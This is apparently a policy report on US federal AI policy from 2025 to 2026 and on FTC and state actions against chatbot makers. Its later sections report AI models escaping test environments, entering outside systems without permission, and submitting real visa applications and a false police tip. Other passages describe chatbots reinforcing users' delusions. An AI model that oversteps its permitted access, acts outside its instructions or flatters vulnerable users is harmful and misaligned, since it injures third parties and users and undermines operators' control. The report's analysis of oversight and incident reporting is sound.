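Biden's 2023 order did not bind the FTC, because it defined "agency" to exclude independent regulators. Biden only encouraged the FTC to use its powers. He also relied on voluntary promises from companies. Earlier that year, more than a dozen had agreed to test their models for weaknesses, share safety information and study AI's risks to society, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025).

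### Bias and regulation in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Federal Register (2025). In it, he named only one fault in AI systems, "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and did not repeat Biden's warnings about fraud, jobs or weapons.

In this order, Trump also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI "dominance". If an agency stopped studying discrimination after that, it may have been following this instruction rather than responding to the change in language.

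In February 2025, Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that governments might use AI for censorship. Biden had worried that AI would displace workers, but Vance said it would make them more productive. He also said that some safety concerns remained, so the speech was less dismissive of safety than its best-known lines suggest.

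The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23. A later fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summed it up as a call for "examining and removing onerous regulations". The plan recommended reviewing all FTC investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommended reviewing the FTC's past orders and settlements, with the aim of changing or canceling some of them.

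This statement came closer than any other official statement about AI that year to telling the FTC what to stop investigating. But it described the unwanted investigations by their effect on companies and did not name any harm that the FTC should ignore. Readers could therefore disagree about whether investigating a chatbot that endangered children would "unduly burden" innovation.

The plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guide to managing AI risks. Biden had listed both disinformation and discrimination as harms less than two years earlier. Trump's advisers still took some risks seriously, including deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the plan did not discuss chatbots' effects on users' mental health.

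On the same day, Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. As an example of the problem, he cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, in images.

Biden and Trump both warned about bias in AI, but they meant different things. Biden was concerned about unfair algorithms that cause people to lose jobs or apartments, which an investigator would look for by comparing decisions about similar applicants from different groups. Trump was concerned about politically slanted answers, and an investigator would test for those by asking models many political questions. An agency could do either investigation thoroughly and learn almost nothing about the other kind of bias.

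### Sacks on "AI psychosis"

On the podcast that August, Sacks compared "AI psychosis" to the panic over social media. He cited an article in which a psychiatrist doubted that chatbots cause psychosis in people who have no other risk factors. Sacks concluded that the cases were an outlet for problems people already had. He agreed that the country had a mental-health crisis, but blamed it on the pandemic and the lockdowns.

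Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from the psychiatrist's point, though that point may well be right. A person can be prone to psychosis for decades and never have an episode unless something triggers one. To find out whether chatbots trigger episodes, researchers would have to compare heavy chatbot users with people who have similar histories but don't use chatbots heavily. Sacks offered no such comparison.

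Sacks's explanation also leads to a different remedy. If illness and lockdowns are the cause, the obvious response is better mental-health care, and there is little reason to ask a company why its chatbot agreed with a user's delusions. But Sacks was giving his opinion on a podcast, and nobody in government had to act on it. Within weeks, FTC chairman Ferguson publicly expressed concern about chatbots and children.

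### The order on state laws

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on December 11, 2025, Trump treated state governments as the main danger. He wrote that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Biden had treated as a harm. Trump said the law might push models toward false answers.

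Trump wrote in the order that a national framework should ensure "that children are protected", and he told his advisers not to propose legislation that would override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. But the order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the section on lawsuits has no exception for child safety. Under the order's wording, the attorney general could challenge a state law on children's chatbots that the president's proposed legislation would not override.

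The proposed federal law made no exception for adults harmed by chatbots. A state that required safeguards for every user could therefore expect less protection under it than a state that limited its safeguards to children.

Two other sections of the order could affect what the public learns about AI. The commerce secretary had to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to "disclose or report information". The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting standard that would replace conflicting state ones. Such a standard could produce consistent national data, as NHTSA's crash-reporting order did, or it could replace demanding state requirements with minimal ones.

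Trump also told the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement within 90 days. The statement had to explain when a state law that makes companies alter a model's truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Biden had only encouraged the FTC to act, but Trump wrote that its chairman "shall" issue the statement. He wrote this six months before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

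### A canceled signing

Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March 2026 but continued to advise Trump. That spring, news outlets reported that the White House was considering government review of new models before release, which would have been a sharp break with its warnings about regulation.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and security on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the cancellation to concerns that Sacks had reportedly raised. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the country was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". If the reports about Sacks are right, his concerns influenced policy more two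 months after he stepped down as AI czar than his podcast remark seems to have done while he held that post.

Trump signed the order privately on June 2. It set up a voluntary review with a 30-day window and imposed no new mandatory rules. BGR called it a scaled-back version of what he had refused to sign. However, Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described the text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. Both accounts could be true if the leaked draft was later than the version Trump refused. If it was the version he refused, the text changed very little during the delay.

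Trump still opened the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by refusing to stifle companies with "overly burdensome regulation". But its policy statement, in the Federal Register (2026), is mostly about protecting computer systems from attack and American inventions from theft. The first deadlines listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* are for securing military and national-security networks. In 2025 Trump had mostly warned that government might spoil AI, and the order added a warning that enemies might use it.

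### The "morally binding" accord

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also reported models that had gone beyond their tests. Trump had emphasized the dangers posed by regulators and foreign enemies, but neither had caused these incidents.

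On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight:

- Companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
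- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. That promise closely matches the summer's incidents, so on this point the president seems to have been responding to events, much as Transportation Secretary LaHood did with Toyota's recalls. Mascellino's summary includes no commitment on children's safety or users' mental health, though people had been reporting both kinds of harm for more than a year.

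Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord has no legal force of its own, and the signatories agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn its terms into law. A company that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one could in principle face an FTC deception case, but it is doubtful that the accord is specific enough to support one.

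Sacks wrote that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, and treated the matter as settled, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

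Trump's emphasis also varied. On November 6 he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". In a *60 Minutes* interview recorded the same day, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind. An agency head who wanted to follow the president's lead could have quoted either remark.

### Renaming AI

Also on September 29, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super" won 65 percent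 of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation.

Under the operative sentence, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), agencies "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting", which goes further than a change of style. The reasons given are all about benefits. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Trump as writing that today's systems "amplify human ingenuity" and do much more than imitate people.

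The executive order that rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" keeps the existing federal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. This arguably includes a program that recommends films. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless Congress or an agency changes them separately, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

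Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline, since he had to send the proposal to the president but did not have to publish it. On December 6, Giella still defined Super Intelligence using the old statutory wording.

Agencies have mostly complied, though slowly. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov website on October 2. By October 29, the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI." NIST said it was updating its communications. But Giella found that a State Department page about AI supply chains used both names, and that six of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their titles. These remaining uses don't necessarily violate the order, which sets no date for the change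 and doesn't require agencies to rewrite old documents.

Trump later called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would do the same. The different terms make federal and state records harder to compare. Anyone who measures federal agencies' interest in AI by counting mentions of the old name would also wrongly find that it collapsed in October 2026. The new name also appears in descriptions of earlier policy, such as the White House's fact sheet on the order, which refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies".

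The new name could also draw attention to dangers that Trump didn't intend to emphasize. The federal government now officially uses "superintelligence" for ordinary chatbots, but in the technology industry the word usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Some of the people who use the word most worry about losing control of such a system, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that this might happen. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. On December 4, Trump said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care with it, according to Giella.

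### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on October 4, 2026. He named four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the FTC chairman, the Pentagon's research chief, and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Clayton and the FTC chairman as its heads. Other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks.

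The Force has 120 days, or until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Trump had not published an order setting out its powers when he announced it. Giella mistakenly credits the Force with guidance on corporate compliance that was announced by a Justice Department task force with a similar name.

Of the four leaders, only the FTC chairman runs an agency that handles consumer complaints. His presence could help get harms to ordinary chatbot users into the report, alongside the cyberattacks and weapons that concern intelligence and defense officials. But it also makes the White House's influence on the FTC harder to detect, because if the FTC later investigates a danger that the report emphasizes, the chairman may have added it to the report himself.

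## Did federal chatbot investigations follow the official framing?

By the time its chairman joined the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, the FTC had taken three major actions on chatbots. It had begun a study of their effects on children, drafted a policy against politically slanted answers, and opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Only the draft policy carried out a published order from the president. The study began a month after David Sacks played down chatbots' harms, and the investigation was under way before the White House accord with AI companies.

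### The study of chatbots and children

On September 11, 2025, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the seven orders went to six corporate groups.

The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve the characters that users talk to, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell parents, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. Some of the answers could cover adults too, since a company describing its tests might explain how its chatbot responds to delusional users of any age. But the FTC said it was particularly interested in children, and its announcement did not mention delusions or adults who become dependent on a chatbot. The FTC did not send an order to the maker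 of Replika, a companion app for adults.

The study left out even some products for children, and none of the seven companies is primarily a toymaker. In a March 2026 letter, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand supported the study but urged the FTC to act against toys with built-in chatbots (Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026)). An Amazon search for such toys returned more than 2,000 results. Some plush toys had told users where to find knives or how to light a match, and one had held sexually explicit conversations.

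Several events in August 2025 explain the study better than the White House's statements do. On August 14, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. On August 25, 44 attorneys general from states and territories wrote to AI companies about such conversations. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) lists both Republicans and Democrats among the signatories. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A Florida mother had brought a similar case against Character Technologies in 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son.

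The law also makes children's cases easier. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, so the FTC can win a case without proving that a chatbot damaged anyone's mental health. No comparable federal law protects adults who develop delusions.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, almost 15 months after it sent the orders. Its social media study took nearly four years, so this isn't unusual. But chatbots change quickly. For example, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and the answers it gave in 2025 may be of little use for understanding how that product works.

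### The Rytr reversal

In December 2025 the FTC canceled a settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service. The agency had accused Rytr in 2024 of offering a tool that wrote detailed consumer reviews from a few words of input, often with specifics the user had not supplied. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The settlement had barred Rytr from selling any service that generated reviews.

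The FTC cited the review of past orders that Trump's AI Action Plan called for when it set the order aside. It also concluded that the original complaint had not met the law's requirements, since the agency had condemned a tool just because people could misuse it.

The White House plan, which recommended a review, probably led the FTC to reconsider the Rytr case, but the appointment of Andrew Ferguson as chairman may have mattered more. He had voted against the case as a commissioner in 2024, well before the plan existed. A chairman who had supported the case could have reviewed it and left the settlement in place. The reversal did not mean that the FTC had given up on AI cases. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, accusing the company of making false claims about how much customers could earn with its software.

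### Ideological steering as deception

Trump's order of December 11, 2025, gave the FTC until March 11, 2026, to issue its policy statement on state AI laws and deception. The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months and then issued only a draft. It released the draft by a 2-0 vote on July 1, 2026, two days after the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The FTC mentioned Trump's order in its announcement, and Ferguson said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. Few agency actions have such a clear link to the White House, but the link here is a formal order, so the draft policy is weak evidence that speeches alone can influence the FTC.

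The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that customers reasonably expect truthful answers because AI companies have advertised, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best possible answers. If a company secretly steers its model toward an ideological goal, it breaks that expectation and may violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices.

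The FTC's draft includes the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort a factual answer to correct "historical injustices", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Many people would call that deceptive. But the FTC also applied the argument to ordinary safeguards, saying that companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups, according to Rozen and Godoy's *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026).

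The FTC mainly targeted Colorado's AI law, which it said coerced companies into advancing the state's ideology. Colorado had already repealed the rules at the center of the dispute, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The FTC also objected to the replacement because it can make AI companies liable when their customers use a product in a discriminatory way.

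In its draft, the FTC says that a state law can't excuse deception, and that federal law overrides state law to the extent that they conflict. But in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), the FTC also allows that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. This weakens the case against Colorado's law, because a company that obeys the state and tells its customers so may be able to comply with both governments.

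### Objections to the draft

The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). To prove deception, the agency must show a misleading claim or omission that would matter to a reasonable customer, a requirement that the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) pointed to in its comment. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objected that the draft policy statement does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

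It is also unclear what an accurate answer would be. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with an AI model trained on the decisions of past managers who undervalued women. Correcting the model would make it worse at predicting whom those managers would have hired but could make it better at predicting who will do the job well. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstood both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The National Consumer Law Center likewise rejected the idea that removing bias deceives consumers in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

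Free-speech groups feared the FTC would end up deciding which answers were true. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, asked the agency to withdraw the draft and return to protecting consumers. Techdirt cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not "un-bias" private expression. That case concerned social media feeds, and courts have not settled how far its reasoning applies to chatbot answers.

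Not all of the objections came from opponents of the administration's AI policy. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that conflicting state laws are a problem but opposed "algorithmic speech policing" in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, supported treating slanted answers as a consumer issue. It argued in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people now rely on AI for legal, financial and medical guidance, so the integrity of its answers is a matter of consumer protection.

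The FTC concentrated on ideology, as Trump had asked it to, but it could have used the same theory against chatbots that flatter their users. GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* (November 2026) reports that chatbots tend to reinforce a user's perspective instead of challenging it. A company that trains its model to please users so they keep talking is also steering answers toward a goal those users did not choose. For someone with delusions, such answers could do far more damage than a slanted account of history.

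The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026. There was no sign of a final version by early December.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC opened its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Trump's accord with AI companies therefore did not lead to the investigation, although the agency confirmed it on September 30, the day after he signed the accord.

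The hacking incidents that companies disclosed during the summer probably did not prompt the investigation either. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. By August 3, attorneys general from Iowa and 14 other states had written to OpenAI about an experimental model that gained access to several computer networks without permission. If that was the same incident, the FTC investigation had begun by August 3.

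State officials acted at about the same time as the FTC or earlier. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a multistate investigation on June 13. State pressure and Trump's June 2 order on AI security are both plausible causes of the FTC's investigation. Without a precise start date or a public statement of why the FTC opened the case, the evidence can't establish which one led to it.

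The FTC said little about what it was looking for. News reports on September 30 mentioned possible unfair or deceptive acts but no specific conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi's source also said the agency planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the two demands to CBS News but declined to comment further.

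The FTC's interest in security incidents suggests that the summer's events changed the investigation, though they did not start it. The incidents also fit the theme of the accord, so the White House may have encouraged the FTC to emphasize them. The accord may have influenced the FTC's willingness to confirm the investigation more than it influenced the investigation itself. Like federal prosecutors, the agency had reason to publicize work that matched the president's message. But the New York Post had already revealed the investigation, so the agency had less to gain from staying silent.

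An AI system that breaks into another organization's computers does not obviously harm the people who use the company's chatbot. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC might connect the hacking to consumer harm through the company's advertising. A company that advertised safeguards it did not have could have deceived its customers, even if the hacking victims never used its products.

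The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Outside evaluators can hold useful evidence, and a demand would not mean the FTC suspected METR of anything. But the FTC's demand to Media Matters gives researchers some reason to worry about what happens to organizations that criticize companies.

No lawsuit, settlement or executive testimony appears to have become public by early December. By then, Ferguson was also co-chairing the Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that companies must report and fix security incidents immediately.

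### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona had Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states accused OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abusing that trust. They alleged that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan attacks, including mass shootings. Iowa also accused it of coaching people to commit suicide (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleged that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents, friends or authorities.

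| Subject | FTC demands, as reported | State lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic, with outside organizations to follow | OpenAI |
| Legal stage | Requests for evidence | Accusations in court |
| Safety claims | Marketing materials | OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety |
| Hacking | Documents on security incidents | OpenAI gives life to "cyberhacking agents" |
| Privacy | Privacy policies | ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information |
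| Suicide and violence | Not mentioned | ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves and others |
| Delusions and medical advice | Not mentioned | ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous advice |

Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports the hacking allegation, so both sets of officials were interested in the summer's incidents. The apparent gaps in the FTC's demands are less certain. The public knows about the more than 100 pages of questions mainly through one anonymous source, and a request for documents on "safeguarding practices" could easily cover how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal user.

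OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are useful context, but an average can be low even when a few teenagers are in serious trouble. If 99 teenagers use a chatbot for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, their average is still under 15 minutes.

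Kentucky sued Character Technologies earlier in 2026, before the eight states filed their suit, alleging that the company's humanlike characters and weak safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

Florida's June lawsuit covered more kinds of harm. The state accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding the risks of self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and addiction, and of collecting data from children under 13 without verified parental consent. It also relied on chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Florida asked the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance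 and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

These cases rely heavily on consumer-protection laws that apply to any business. That could make them harder for the Justice Department to challenge than the AI-specific laws Trump criticized in his December order. A Republican attorney general could therefore sue a chatbot company without defending the kind of state regulation the president opposed.

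The lawsuits also came after Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state. State officials could reasonably have sued OpenAI because they expected a similar result, whatever the White House thought of chatbots.

### The FDA and mental-health chatbots

GAO reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025. But the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental-health care by November 2026. Two companies had advertised that their products qualified for faster FDA review, which does not guarantee approval.

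The FDA's authority depends largely on what a company intends its product to do. An app sold as a treatment for depression can count as a medical device, while a general assistant that gives the same advice may not, because its maker offers it for many everyday tasks. The agency faced a similar question about intent when it tried to regulate nicotine in the 1990s.

In November 2025, three months after Sacks dismissed concern about AI psychosis, the FDA asked its outside advisers how it should evaluate mental-health devices that use generative AI. Sacks's remark did not stop the agency from discussing the subject, but the meeting was about products that companies might submit for approval. ChatGPT, which some people use for emotional support, may never go through that process, and experts told GAO that the safeguards on such chatbots may not work.

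### Did the White House message make a difference?

The three FTC actions differ on the tests of timing, selective attention and comparison with outside bodies. The study of children came after Sacks's remark but went in a different direction, and state officials of both parties were already interested in the problem it examined. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic started before the accord. Lawsuits, deaths, press reports and state action are good alternative explanations for both.

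White House influence is clearest in the draft on ideological steering. States and private plaintiffs brought many cases about children and self-harm, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. But far fewer officials outside Washington treated politically slanted answers as a consumer problem. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, was an exception. In July 2025 he demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Bailey suggested the companies might be deceiving consumers, much as the FTC later argued. He acted five months before Trump's order to the FTC, so some Republican officials had reached the idea without it.

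The public showed limited interest in the FTC's draft. The official record listed 40 comments on July 20, with 11 days left in the comment period, compared with more than 2,600 near the end of the FTC's 2025 request for comment on social media censorship. More comments surely arrived in the final days, and the agency posts comments only after processing them. But there is little sign that many complaints about slanted chatbots led to the policy.

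The strongest evidence of selective attention concerns adults. People had complained to the FTC about delusions before its 2025 study, and the states named delusions in their lawsuits. In December 2025, a group of attorneys general led by Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia warned AI companies about delusional answers. The FTC has announced no comparable action on behalf of adults. This fits both Sacks's description of AI psychosis as a panic and the emphasis on children in Trump's December order.

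It also fits the simpler explanation that these cases are hard to win. If the FTC blamed a chatbot's design for a user's delusions, the company would point to any earlier illness. Children's cases raise fewer doubts about personal responsibility and appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. But concern about children was not unanimous. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. That month, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) used Sacks's phrase "moral panic" to warn against bans and other blunt restrictions.

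The FTC has not published findings from its study or its investigation, so it is too early to tell whether they will depart from the official message, as NHTSA's and NASA's did when the agencies found no electronic cause for Toyota's sudden acceleration. A report on the seven companies that included harms to adults, or a case against OpenAI over delusions, would suggest that the agency had followed the evidence beyond the dangers its leaders emphasized.

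## What do reporting systems record about harm from chatbot conversations?

Whether an agency investigates harm to adults depends partly on whether records of that harm exist. In a hypothetical case, a 38-year-old accountant in California with no previous psychiatric diagnosis starts asking a general-purpose chatbot about physics. Within six weeks he is talking to it for five hours a night. The chatbot repeatedly tells him that he has discovered a new law of nature, and when he writes that colleagues plan to steal his discovery, it agrees that he should trust no one. He stops sleeping and going to work. His sister takes him to an emergency room, and doctors keep him on a psychiatric ward for ten days because of his delusions.

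Nobody has all the information about this case. The hospital's doctors have diagnosed him but haven't read the conversations. The company has the conversations but doesn't know that he is in the hospital. His sister knows something about both but probably doesn't know whom to tell. Hospitals must report serious injuries that medical devices may have caused, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a medical device.

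### The Super Intelligence Force's system

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form and found the real one when the practice copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

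The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Read literally, this covers the accountant's hospitalization, which is an incident involving a model. The Force also told Anthropic to help "any harmed Americans". But its leaders were reacting to the misuse of government systems, described reporting as a national-security obligation, and named no penalty for failing to disclose. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that the demand didn't cover a user's delusions.

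The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, in charge of building a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. The accountant's case involved no breach, hack or jailbreak, so it would have to count as one of the "other issues". Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the government would see the reports.

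At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the study will cover attacks on computer systems and vital infrastructure, biological threats and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The advisers could examine chatbots that feed delusions under the last topic, but the list doesn't require them to.

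The most detailed federal definition of an AI incident is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which AI agents, systems that can act on their own toward a goal, take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. Its examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without authorization.

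The accountant's chatbot did none of these things. It kept a conversation going, as it was designed to do. It arguably broke the company's policy against reinforcing delusions, but the definition covers "implicit policies" only if they set the limits of the agent's task or keep humans in charge. The agencies also suggest judging an incident's severity partly by its effect on "internal or external systems", but they don't mention its effect on a user's health.

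The guidance does advise companies to track near-misses and give affected outsiders a way to report incidents. The accountant's sister could use such a channel if the company accepted reports about its users' health, but the guidance doesn't recommend accepting them.

The incentives may also favor reporting security incidents. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, says the Force urged agencies in November to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report critical security incidents. The item gives conflicting dates for the meeting, so its details may be unreliable. If the account is right, a company would gain some protection by reporting a hack but not by reporting a user's hospitalization.

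### State laws on catastrophic risk

California was the first state to require incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under it, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
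- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- There is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

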